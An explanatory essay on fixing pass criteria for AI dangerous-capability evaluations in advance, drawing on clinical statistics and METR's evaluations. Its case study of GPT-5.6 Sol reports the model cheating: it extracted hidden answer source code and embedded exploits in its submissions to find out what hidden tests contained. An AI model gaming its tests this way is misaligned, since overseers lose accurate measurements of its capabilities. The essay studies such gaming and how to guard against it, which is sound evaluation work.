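# Fixing evaluation thresholds before the results, and detecting later changes to them

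## What a pass criterion consists of and how it can be changed

An evaluation is a test whose result someone intends to act on. For example, a regulator approves or rejects a drug, a bank keeps or retires a credit model, and an AI developer releases or withholds a system. The pass criterion is the complete rule that turns the result into that decision. If the people who apply the rule can choose it after seeing the result, the test barely constrains them, because most results would pass under some reasonable-looking rule. The standard remedy is preregistration, which means recording the pass criterion and the analysis plan, with a date that others can check, before anyone knows the results. Preregistration has the longest history in clinical trials and bank model validation, and is new in AI testing.

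Among AI tests, fixing the pass criterion before the results matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do something that would enable severe harm. Several developers tie these evaluations to decisions through a frontier safety policy, a published statement of which capabilities or risks require which safeguards.

For example, a developer might write a test of 100 questions on hazardous knowledge and decide that an AI model passes if it answers fewer than 20 correctly. The questions call for short written answers, so guessing would add almost nothing to the score. Two honest people could still apply this criterion to the same model and reach opposite verdicts, even though it sounds complete.

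### The parts

The measure is the quantity that the test yields, here the number of correct answers. It is a proxy for how much the model would help a person who wanted to do harm, which nobody can measure directly. The scoring rule specifies who marks each answer right or wrong, against what key, and how to treat half-right answers and refusals. A refusal might count as a wrong answer, or as no answer at all on the ground that it shows nothing about what the model knows. The cases counted are the questions that enter the total and the version of the model that is tested.

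The number of attempts is easy to overlook. A model rarely produces the same text twice, so the developer has to decide how many times to ask each question, how many times to run the whole test, and whether to count the average, best or latest result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for capabilities relevant to severe risks, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first adjust the software around the model on a small development set of tasks, then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. They have to restart some runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work with, and several people review the runs that look suspicious and rescore them where necessary. These steps are sensible, but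 each leaves something to a person's judgement.

The threshold, or cut-off, is the number that separates passing from failing. In the example it is 20, so the highest passing score is 19. The last part of the criterion is the consequence. Suppose the developer in the example has promised to add and test safeguards before releasing any model that fails.

### Seven ways to get a failing model through

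The developer now runs the test, and the model fails with 23 correct answers. Each row of the table changes only one part of the criterion.

| What changes | How the model gets through | Published threshold | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The limit goes up to 25 | 25 | 23 |
| Measure | The developer subtracts the 11 correct answers that a person with a search engine achieves | 20 | 12 |
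| Scoring rule | A second grader marks four partly right answers as wrong | 20 | 19 |
| Cases counted | Four questions that the model got right drop out as flawed | 20 | 19 of 96 |
| Attempts | The developer repeats the test until one run comes in under 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Reading of a word | "Model" now means the model behind its safety filter | 20 | 6 |
| Consequence | A failing model now needs an internal review, and release goes ahead meanwhile | 20 | 23 |

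Of the seven changes, only raising the limit alters the published threshold. Someone who compared the old and new policies by looking only for a different number would catch that change and miss the other six. Weakening the consequence is the hardest to see from the figures, because the threshold and the score stay the same and the model still officially fails.

None of these changes is obviously unreasonable, which is a large part of the difficulty. A count that subtracts what a search engine already provides is arguably a better measure of danger than a raw count, because it isolates what the model adds. But a developer who adopts it after learning that the raw count was 23 has switched to a measure under which its model passes. Clinical researchers call the equivalent in their field outcome switching, which means reporting a different main outcome from the one registered for the trial.

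When the threshold is a count, as it is here, withdrawing a question can never move the model closer to failing, because it either removes a correct answer or leaves the count unchanged. But when the threshold is a share, such as 20 per cent, withdrawing questions that the model got wrong raises its score. Without the four correct answers, the model has 19 out of 96, or 19.8 per cent, and passes under either type of threshold. If it had got those four questions wrong, it would have 23 out of 96, or 24 per cent, and would fail under both.

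Repeating an evaluation can produce a passing score by luck. If the model had an independent 23 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, a single run would score under 20 about one time in five, and at least one of five runs would do so about two times in three. Real models vary less than that. METR found that on tasks which take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied only on the rest. This consistency narrows the spread of scores, so it takes longer to get a passing run, but it does not prevent someone from repeating the evaluation until they get one if no limit on the number of runs was agreed. Someone can also lower the score by reducing the number of attempts at each question. If the original plan gave the model ten attempts and credited it with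 any correct one, allowing only one attempt will lower the score without changing the stated threshold.

Reinterpreting a word is the least visible of the changes made before the consequence stage, because the text may not be edited at all. The ambiguity over "model" is realistic. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a version that METR's summary of the evaluation calls "railfree" (METR, 2026), presumably one without the usual safeguards. The two could score very differently on a test of hazardous knowledge, and a criterion that mentions only "the model" covers either.

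### Why "loosening" and not "lowering"

Lowering the pass mark in a school exam makes passing easier. On the hazardous-knowledge test, a high score is bad, so lowering the limit from 20 to 15 would make passing harder. To understand a report that a developer "lowered its threshold", readers have to know whether high scores are good or bad, and most newspaper readers won't. The term "loosening" avoids this problem because it covers any change that makes passing easier, whichever way the number moves. It also covers changes that involve no number, such as a weaker consequence. The opposite is "tightening".

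Whether a scoring rule is strict or lenient can depend on how the score is used as well as on its scale. Suppose a developer advertises a high score on a programming test, but under its safety policy the same score is a warning sign. A scoring rule that lowers the score is then strict for the advertisement and lenient for the safety policy.

### What counts as a retroactive change

A retroactive change is a change to a pass criterion made after someone with influence over it has learned anything about the results. A manager who has heard that the model "did a bit too well" knows enough to want a higher limit, even if she doesn't know that the exact score was 23. The change is still retroactive if someone else edits the document.

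Calling a change retroactive describes only when it was made, and the change may still be right. It is an amendment when the people responsible declare it, date it, explain it and keep the earlier version, so that others can judge the reasons. This requires good records. An audit trail records who changed what and when, and preserves the earlier entry. A hash commitment only shows whether a document has changed. It is a short fingerprint of the document, published in advance, that anyone holding the document can later check it against.

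Correcting a genuine error in the answer key does not change the criterion. If the key to question 41 contains the wrong chemical formula, a model that gave the right one was marked down by mistake, and fixing the key brings the marking back into line with the criterion's original wording, "correctly". But the way a developer searches for errors can still bias the result. A developer that rechecks all 100 keys will find both mistakes that raised the score and mistakes that lowered it. One that rechecks only the 23 answers the model got right can find only mistakes whose correction lowers the score. Each correction may be sound, but checking selectively loosens the test.

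METR's record includes examples of declared changes, though to a measurement rather than a pass criterion. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. The log on its results page has an entry for 3 March 2026 reading "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements" (regularisation is an adjustment that keeps a fitted curve from following its data too closely). This was a correction in the strict sense, whereas the move to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, changed the cases counted. METR (2026) published the old and new estimates side by side in the post announcing the new set. The doubling time of leading models' horizon barely changed over the whole series, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165.3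 to 130.8 days. Readers who suspected that the new tasks were causing the faster trend could see how much difference they made, and METR also published the data for both versions.

A developer may also be able to interpret a vague criterion in its own favor without changing it. If the criterion doesn't specify whether "model" includes the safety filter, a developer that counts the filtered score has not departed from it. Critics can fairly object that the developer chose the convenient reading, but the fault is in the original wording, which was written before the result. Comparing the earlier and later texts will show no difference.

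Words of degree are especially prone to this. In a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would leave AI research at its developer, Anthropic, "dramatically accelerated", and added that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. In November METR reported on a longer investigation inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked already crossed. Somebody else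 could accept every figure and still disagree that the acceleration was dramatic, particularly if the true figure was nearer 1.3 than 3. That disagreement would be about interpretation and would not be evidence that anyone had changed a criterion.

Exploratory analysis is the remaining case that people confuse with a retroactive change. After recording the fail, the developer might sort the 23 correct answers by topic and notice that 15 of them concern a single family of toxins. This unplanned analysis may be the most useful result of the test, and it does no harm as long as the developer says that it came afterwards and leaves the fail in place. It becomes a retroactive change if the developer then announces that toxins were never the main concern and that the model passes on the remaining 8 answers.

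### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a hard case for these distinctions because the scoring rule mattered more than almost anything the model did. METR gives a model over a hundred software tasks and fits a logistic curve to the outcomes. The curve is S-shaped and runs from likely success on short tasks to likely failure on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. The difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, which METR defines as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had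 evaluated with the same basic agent software.

METR's standard method marks such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts gave about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs of one model. Counting the attempts as successes changes the scoring rule, while discarding them changes the cases counted.

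The spread is so wide because the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent depends mostly on the long tasks, and there are few of them. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes leaves too few failures on long tasks, so the curve crosses 50 per cent at lengths the tasks do not cover. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks, and it did not consider any of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

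METR made no retroactive change. It applied its existing rule on cheating and printed the alternatives next to the result so that readers could see how much the result depended on the rule. No pass mark depended on the number, but suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of 24 hours or more. The model would pass at 11.3 hours and fail at 71 or 270. A developer with no prior rule on cheating could choose the verdict by choosing how to count cheating runs. It could defend any choice in good faith, arguing that a cheating run did not solve the task, that it showed nothing either way, or that it took real skill.

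A rule fixed beforehand would have settled which figure counts. This is especially useful when the developer sees the text before the public does, because anyone who preferred another figure would have to ask openly to amend a rule already on record. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but cautions readers against treating the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

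Marking a cheating run as a failure treats a model that could have solved the task but took a shortcut the same as one that could not solve it. That may be acceptable for comparing models over time, but for a danger limit it is the lenient choice, because it gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do. Fixing the rule in advance would have made the leniency consistent, but it would not have made 11.3 hours the right answer. The developer would also have had to say whether the central estimate or the upper end of the interval must stay below the limit, since the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours and so includes the imaginary limit of 24.

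METR's definition of "cheating" is careful, but it depends on what each task disallows, and METR believes that the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Detection matters as much as the definition, because an exploit that METR's automated searches and manual checks miss counts as an ordinary success. A preregistered plan could name the reviewers, keep them from seeing the running total, and fix the instructions for every task. But it could hardly list every exploit in advance, since a new model may find ones nobody has thought of.

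A plan can specify in advance what happens if the test breaks down. The developer could have written that if the verdict depends on how cheating is treated, the test is inconclusive and the model counts as failing until another named test clears it. METR had to rely on judgement in the same situation. It looked at other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-run trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. On that basis, it did not believe that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. That may well have been right, but nobody had fixed beforehand how much weight this evidence should carry. A developer judging its own model in the same way would have been free to weigh the evidence as it liked once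 the test gave no clear result.

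## Why a cut-off chosen after the results misleads

For the 100-question test, elementary probability shows how much a developer gains from choosing late. Suppose that the model's true success rate is 22 per cent, meaning that it would correctly answer 22 per cent of an endless supply of similar questions. The limit of 20 exists to stop such a model, but a hundred questions are only a sample, and the score will vary by luck. If the model has an independent 22 per cent chance on each question, the probability of exactly x correct answers is

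C(100, x) × 0.22^x × 0.78^(100 − x),

where C(100, x) counts the ways of picking x questions out of 100. Summing this from 0 to 19 gives 27.8 per cent, so the model slips through a little more than one time in four. Summing it from 0 to 24 gives 73.2 per cent. With a limit of 25, in other words, the same model passes nearly three times in four.

Suppose the developer fixes no limit in advance and, once it has the score, could make a respectable case for 20, 22 or 25. The model's chances of passing under these limits are 27.8, 46.1 and 73.2 per cent. Any score under 20 or 22 is also under 25, so a developer that will choose whichever limit the model passes is in effect using a limit of 25, even if it announces a lower one. The model's chance of passing is then 73.2 per cent, compared with an average of 49 per cent across the three limits.

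The announced limits may still look strict. If the developer always announces the tightest limit that the model meets, it will announce 20 in 28 per cent of tests, 22 in 18 per cent and 25 in 27 per cent. In almost two-thirds of the passes, readers will see a tighter limit than 25, the one actually in force.

Raising the cut-off increases the chance of passing proportionally more for more dangerous models. A model with a true rate of 30 per cent scores under 20 in fewer than 1 in 100 tests, but under 25 in about 11 in 100. The choice hardly matters for models whose true rates are far from the cut-offs. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent passes more than 99 per cent of the time under any of the three, and one with a true rate of 40 per cent almost never passes.

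### Several criteria or several attempts

Limits on a single score are nested, which is why only the loosest counts. A different measure, a second grader or another run can each pass a model that the others would fail, so here every extra option adds something. Let a be the chance that a model which ought to fail passes one criterion by luck. It fails that criterion with probability 1 − a. If there are k criteria and they are independent, it fails all of them with probability (1 − a)^k, and therefore passes at least one with probability

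1 − (1 − a)^k.

With a = 0.05 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6 per cent. With ten criteria it is 40 per cent, and with fourteen the model is more likely than not to pass at least one. The same formula applies to independent reruns. In five reruns, the model with a 22 per cent rate has about an 80 per cent chance of scoring under 20 at least once.

Criteria are independent if passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another. Criteria applied to the same answers are seldom independent, because a model that was lucky in its questions will tend to look harmless on every measure. If five criteria always agreed, the chance of passing at least one would stay at 5 per cent. If they all agreed half the time and were independent the other half, it would be about 14 per cent. If no two criteria ever passed the same model, the chance would be higher than for independent criteria, but only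 25 per cent, the sum of the five separate chances. Reruns are correlated too, because models tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same task, as METR found with GPT-5.

In *Why do so many prognostic factors fail to pan out?*, Hilsenbeck, Clark and McGuire (1992) simulated breast cancer patients, gave each one a value on a marker unrelated to relapse, and looked for the cut-off that best separated patients who relapsed early from those who did not. A single prespecified cut-off would produce a falsely "significant" separation 5 per cent of the time. Trying 10 cut-offs produced one about 25 per cent of the time, and trying 50 about 38 per cent, which is five to eight times the rate for a single cut-off. If the tests were independent, the rates would be 40 and 92 per cent. The simulated rates are lower because moving a cut-off by one step shifts only a few patients from one group to the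 other, so neighbouring cut-offs give nearly the same result.

When Hilsenbeck and colleagues tested the cut-off selected by their search once on a fresh set of patients, the error rate returned to 5 per cent, however many cut-offs they had searched. The search also gave too favourable a picture when the marker had some value. With a true difference of six percentage points in five-year relapse-free survival, a search over 50 cut-offs found a significant result about 60 per cent of the time, but the test on new patients confirmed a significant result less than 20 per cent of the time.

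### "Optimal" cut-offs in medicine

For years, cancer researchers chose cut-offs after seeing patients' results. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) describes the usual procedure for deciding whether a tumour marker predicts survival. The researchers split the patients at each observed level of the marker in turn. Each time, they compare the two groups' survival times with a log-rank test, which gives a P-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the marker were unrelated to survival. They then call the cut-off with the lowest P-value "optimal" and report that P-value as though they had tried no other cut-off.

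An irrelevant marker should get a P-value below 0.05 in 5 per cent of studies. When researchers try many cut-offs and keep the one with the lowest P-value, the rate rises to around 40 per cent, according to Altman, citing *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994). A P-value of 0.002 obtained this way is about as strong as evidence as 0.05 from a cut-off fixed in advance. Altman found three recent examples of the practice by looking quickly through a few issues of one cancer journal. In a breast cancer study, correcting for the search raised P-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 to 0.29 and 0.06, so neither marker was significant at the usual level. The study had named one of them, the share of tumour cells copying their DNA, as the strongest predictor of relapse. The bias carries over when researchers compare the marker with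 established risk factors, because they use the cut-off already chosen to make the marker look best.

Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, checked the 40 per cent figure using data on the same marker from 109 breast cancer patients in Freiburg. They reassigned the marker's values among the patients at random, which destroyed any real link with survival, and then searched for the best cut-off. They repeated this 100 times and got 44 significant results. None of the 100 estimates of the marker's effect was near zero, although the true effect was zero, because the search always found some cut-off that seemed to matter.

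On the unshuffled data, the best cut-off suggested that patients above it had 2.4 times the risk of those below, with a P-value of 0.007. A known formula corrects for the search:

corrected P = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln[(1 − ε)² / ε²] + 4φ(z)/z

Here z is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the smallest P-value, φ(z) is the height of the curve there, and ε is the share of patients at each end of the range whose values the researchers did not try as cut-offs. With P = 0.007 and ε = 0.1, the corrected value is 0.123, which is almost no evidence. Applied to the shuffled data, the formula left 5 significant results in 100, the number expected by chance.

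The correction is possible only because the researchers know exactly which cut-offs they searched. A developer that settled on a limit of 25 after a few meetings has no ε to put into the formula, and neither do readers of its announcement. Readers of many cancer papers could not apply the correction either because, as Altman notes, the papers did not explain how their cut-offs had been chosen.

Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results also makes the test itself look more accurate than it is. A screening test's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity, the share of ill people whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears. Several groups have studied how late choice inflates these figures, mostly with simulated data, including Leeflang, Moons and colleagues in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues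 (2024) measured the effect on real patients in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, and treated the pool as a whole population whose true figures they knew. The best cut-off in this population was a score of 8 or more, with a sensitivity of 80.4 per cent and a specificity of 82.0 per cent. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and chose for each sample the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in that sample. The table shows how far the average sensitivity in the samples was from the true figure.

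| Participants in each sample | Error when the sample picks the cut-off (percentage points) | Error when the cut-off stays at 8 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.1 |

Specificity stayed within a point of the truth throughout. The exaggeration of five or six points comes from the choice of cut-off alone, without any selective publication of the cut-offs that look good. It is also typical of practice, because the median study in the pool had 194 participants, of whom 28 were depressed. The chosen cut-offs varied more than the accuracy figures. In samples of 100 they ranged from 2 to 21, though every sample came from the same population. Researchers who get an unusual cut-off often conclude that their patients need a different one, but Levis and colleagues suggest that chance frequently explains the difference.

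Larger samples shrink the bias in this case because everyone is looking for the most accurate cut-off, and more data brings them closer to it. A longer test does not shrink the bias when a developer chooses the limit to get a pass. With 400 questions and limits in the same proportion, the 22 per cent model gets under 80 only about 15 per cent of the time, so it usually fails if the limit stays there. But if the developer raises the limit to 100, the equivalent of 25 in a hundred, the model passes about 92 per cent of the time, because more questions establish more firmly that its true rate is near 22 per cent, which is below the new limit.

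### Why the limit looks different after a failure

Someone who sets a cut-off before the test does not know how any model will score, so she has to weigh the risk of releasing a dangerous model against the risk of holding back a harmless one, across all the models that might be tested. If she sets it after a model has scored 23, she is deciding about that one model, and she knows its launch date and what a delay would cost. Releasing the model might cause harm, but failing it would certainly set back her colleagues.

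*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-meaning government that takes the whole future into account can run into this problem, so it doesn't require weak will or short-sightedness. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with costly dams. A government that decides each question on its merits at the time will leave the empty plain unprotected but build dams once there are houses. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Each decision is right when the government makes it, but the outcome is the one it wanted to avoid. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best as seen from the start but is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

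Patents work the same way. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it is efficient, but if a government were known to cancel patents for that reason, people would invent less.

The argument depends on what other people expect. If nobody could foresee the government's decision, deciding late would be an advantage, because the government would know more. People inside an AI company can foresee a good deal. Teams that expect the company to raise the limit will promise launch dates and put off work on safeguards. By the time the model scores 23, failing it is worse for the company than it would have been if everyone had believed in the limit, and raising the limit may be the best option left.

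The developer also gains little by raising the limit when a score exceeds it. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. A policymaker who can decide afresh each time keeps trying to lower unemployment this way, but people come to expect the higher inflation, so the country ends up with more inflation and the same unemployment. Similarly, a pass will stop reassuring outsiders once they learn that the developer always raises the limit to fit the score.

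The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as "No flood relief, period," from rules that set out in advance different responses to different circumstances. A developer could write a rule of the second kind, stating what it will do if several questions turn out to be flawed. It would still have an incentive to break that rule later. Kydland and Prescott trace this problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers consider how their choices shape earlier expectations. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem there. For a test limit, it helps if any change needs the agreement of someone who loses nothing when the test is failed.

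### Choosing without noticing

People also move limits without meaning to cheat. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known, makes this easy. A manager who sees a score of 23 may sincerely remember thinking that the limit of 20 was rather strict. Without a dated record, neither she nor anyone else can check that memory.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can have too much freedom in their analysis even if they ran only one, because they would have run a different and equally reasonable analysis if the data had come out differently. Researchers usually take this criticism as an accusation of fishing, which means running many analyses and reporting the best, and dismiss it because they know they ran only one. A preregistered test has the form T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for every choice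 about which cases to exclude, how to code them and what to compare. When those choices depend on the data, the test becomes T(y; φ(y)).

One of Gelman and Loken's examples closely resembles removing flawed questions from an AI test. A study reported that men's arm circumference, in combination with their social status, predicted their views on redistributing wealth. Among the American participants, the effect was not significant on the questionnaire used in Denmark. The researchers noticed that two of the items were unreliable in the United States, and the effect became significant when they removed them. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may have made perfect sense. But the researchers would have had less reason to inspect the items if the result had already been significant.

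A developer can get the same result without comparing two criteria. Suppose it rechecks its questions only when a model scores between 20 and 24, and always finds enough flawed questions that dropping them brings the score under 20. In each test it applies one rule once and has a good reason for every question it drops. But over many tests, the 22 per cent model passes 73 per cent of the time, exactly as if the limit had been 25.

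Starting with a clear hypothesis does not fully protect against choosing a test to suit the results, because a hypothesis in words usually corresponds to many possible statistical tests. The psychologist Daryl Bem claimed evidence that students could sense in advance where an erotic picture would appear on a screen, but found no such ability with other pictures. When critics pointed to the many comparisons open to him, he and two colleagues answered that earlier research had led him to predict the result for erotic pictures, and that he had included the others to see whether students could anticipate those as well. Gelman and Loken see no reason to doubt him, but argue that his theory would have fit other patterns equally well, such as students doing worse than chance on the erotic pictures because arousal interfered. Similarly, a developer may have believed all along that its model must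 not give a novice substantial help with a weapon, and still have had dozens of possible pass criteria to choose from.

Gelman and Loken defend criticising people for what they would have done with results they never got. This can seem unfair, and they concede that it sounds paradoxical, but they argue that anyone who uses a P-value has already accepted such reasoning, because a P-value describes what would happen with other data. The 27.8 per cent chance of passing also describes what would happen with other data, so it applies to the test only if the limit would have been 20 whatever the score.

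Choosing a limit after the results doesn't change the score, which is one reason some researchers doubt that preregistration adds much. A reader who knows that a model scored 23 can apply her own limit. She is worse off if she is told only that the model passed, or if the developer also changed the measure or the questions and she can't reconstruct the original result.

### A limit fixed early can still be wrong

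Fixing the limit beforehand removes the advantage of choosing late but does not correct any other fault in the limit. A developer that set, a year in advance, a limit of 50 per cent would pass a model with a true rate of 30 per cent almost every time, and its records would be in order. Altman complains that an "optimal" cut-off has no clinical meaning, and the same may be true of a round number chosen early.

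The depression questionnaire has a standard cut-off of 10, which researchers set long before most of the studies in the pool. According to Levis and colleagues, an earlier analysis of the pooled studies confirmed that 10 works best when clinicians check the diagnosis with a semistructured interview, which leaves room for their judgement. When lay interviewers use a fully scripted interview, 8 works best. A study of the scripted kind that fixed its cut-off at 10 beforehand would accurately measure how well 10 performs, but a doctor who relied on it would miss depressed people whom a cut-off of 8 would have caught. The doctor might also reasonably prefer a lower cut-off in one clinic than in another, depending on how much harm a missed case does in each.

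A limit needs to allow for luck. If the developer regards a true rate of 20 per cent as dangerous and wants a model with that rate to pass no more than 5 per cent of the time, the limit on a 100-question test has to be set so that 14 or more is a fail, because such a model has a 4.7 per cent chance of scoring 13 or less. Anyone who already knew that the model had scored 17 would be hard to persuade to accept that limit, because the model would fail.

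## Preregistering an AI evaluation

The preregistration has to record every part of the pass criterion, not just the limit, because any part can change. It needs enough detail that an outsider with only the plan and the model's answers would reach the same verdict.

### What the plan has to fix

The plan must name the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to publish both. Safeguards can make a model appear to lack knowledge that an attacker could get by bypassing them, and retraining a model to remove them sometimes lowers its performance too. If the plan specifies only "without safeguards", the developer can choose among several versions after seeing their scores.

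A model's name may not be enough to identify it. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested AI research agents. A setting in their software named a Claude model, but the requests went to DeepSeek models. They therefore checked the model identity that the provider returned with each answer. For one model, however, the provider gave no version number for the weights (the numbers that training produces). A developer testing its own model can record a fingerprint of the weights file.

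Prompts, tools and budgets matter because they can greatly change a model's score. Elicitation is the work of finding the conditions under which a model performs best. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3 per cent under standard conditions and 52.6 per cent with better software around it. Adding a larger budget and taking the best of five answers raises the score to 63.7 per cent. Too little elicitation makes a test for dangerous capabilities less strict, because a badly prompted model can look harmless.

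The developer can't write the best prompts for a model it has never used, but it can set in advance a minimum number of staff hours to spend on them, a set of practice questions, and the point at which it will stop changing the prompts. *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording what changed in each refinement, why, and how it affected the results.

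Fixing the number of runs is of little use unless the plan also specifies how to combine their scores. In the invented example, the model averages 47.3 per cent but scores 68.8 per cent in its best run. A panel of experts regards any score over 65 per cent as highly concerning, so whether the model crosses that line depends on whether the developer uses the mean or the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues expect these two figures to be the most informative in most cases, and think the maximum may deserve extra weight when a single dangerous answer could do harm. Extra runs on the same questions show how consistent the model is, but they don't remove the element of chance in which questions the developer wrote.

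The plan specifies the scoring rule and the graders. If another AI model does the grading, the plan identifies that model and describes how people will check a sample of its grades.

Some answers will be missing or unreadable. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) rerun each invalid answer once with the same settings and drop it if the second attempt fails. If more than half of a model's answers are invalid, they discard its results. That works for their study, which calculates percentages of valid answers. But on the 100-question test, dropping answers can only help the model, so it is safer to count them as correct.

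A broken test can also make a model look harmless. If the search tool crashes halfway through, the model scores low and passes. Ning and colleagues guard against a similar problem with positive controls, which are tasks that a working setup should complete. They ran 45 controls in each of their main audits, and all succeeded. The plan should specify how many failed controls void the run, and someone should check the controls before anyone knows the main score.

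Finally, the plan needs a threshold that allows for luck and a decision for every possible result, including one too close to call.

### A preregistration for the 100-question test

The developer still accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a model whose true rate is 20 per cent, so a model passes a single run only if it scores 13 or lower. The developer's plan could fit on one page.

| Item | What the developer records |
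|---|---|
| Model | The final weights, identified by fingerprint, with the safety filter off and after retraining to stop refusals |
| Prompts and tools | One prompt file, web search, and at most 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer |
| Elicitation | At least 200 staff hours on 50 practice questions; the prompts then freeze, before the model sees any test question |
| Runs | One run, with one answer to each of the 100 questions |
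| Scoring | Two outside biologists mark against the key without seeing each other's marks or the total; a third settles disagreements; half-right answers and refusals count as correct |
| Exclusions | An outside expert checks all the questions and keys beforehand; no question drops out after the run starts |
| Verdict | 12 or fewer correct: pass. 20 or more: fail. From 13 to 19: one run on a reserve set of 100 new questions, with 13 or fewer a pass and anything higher a fail |
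| Consequence | After a pass, release may go ahead. After a fail, it waits until an outside tester confirms that the safeguards work. Nothing goes out between the two runs |
| Technical failure | The developer reruns a lost answer once; if it is lost again, it counts as correct. The run is void if more than five answers are lost for good or the model misses more than two of 20 harmless control questions. Staff decide this before the biologists start marking. A second void run counts as a fail |
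| Changes | Any change is a dated amendment that keeps the earlier text and says what its authors knew of the results |

The reserve set is used when the first result is ambiguous. A model with a true rate of 20 per cent has a 2.5 per cent chance of scoring 12 or less and passing immediately. It has a 43.5 per cent chance of scoring between 13 and 19, in which case it has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing on the reserve questions. Its total chance of passing is 0.025 + 0.435 × 0.047, or about 4.6 per cent. If the first limit had stayed at 13, the second chance would have raised the total to 6.6 per cent, which is more than the developer had agreed to accept.

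A model with a true rate of 10 per cent passes 88 per cent of the time under a single limit of 13, and 97 per cent of the time under this plan, because it gets a second chance. The developer therefore holds back fewer harmless models without passing any more of the dangerous ones. However, it has to write another 100 questions beforehand, because if it wrote them after seeing a score of 15, it could choose easier or harder ones.

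Somebody still had to decide that 20 per cent was dangerous and that these questions represent the knowledge an attacker needs. But both decisions are on record, so critics can dispute them before a product launch depends on the result.

### Public, sealed or with a third party

A plan is easiest for others to check when it is in a public registry. Thomas and colleagues preregistered their experiment on AsPredicted, which uses a short form with a fixed set of questions, and linked to the entry in their paper. When a plan is public, a critic who finds a word vague can object before the results give the developer a reason to defend one reading of it.

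However, publishing the whole plan for the 100-question test would be reckless. The questions and answer key could help someone build a weapon, and the prompts that overcome refusals could help people misuse other models. Even a list of topics may reveal which steps experts consider hardest. Publication would also spoil the test for later use, because future models might learn the answers in training, or a developer might train its model to fail these particular questions.

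A developer can instead publish only a hash commitment to the plan and keep the text private. This hides the hazardous parts, but it also prevents outsiders from objecting to a vague criterion in advance. The commitment proves nothing until someone reads the plan and compares it with the results. If the plan is too dangerous ever to publish, the developer will need a trusted reader to do this.

A developer can also give its plan to an independent third party at the start. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share sensitive details with such a party, for example a government AI safety institute, instead of including them in their reports, and that they publish a statement from it. The third party can point out gaps in the plan and hold the answer key. The public then has to trust its competence and independence, and an evaluator that relies on the developer for access, or needs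 its approval to publish, may not want to press a complaint.

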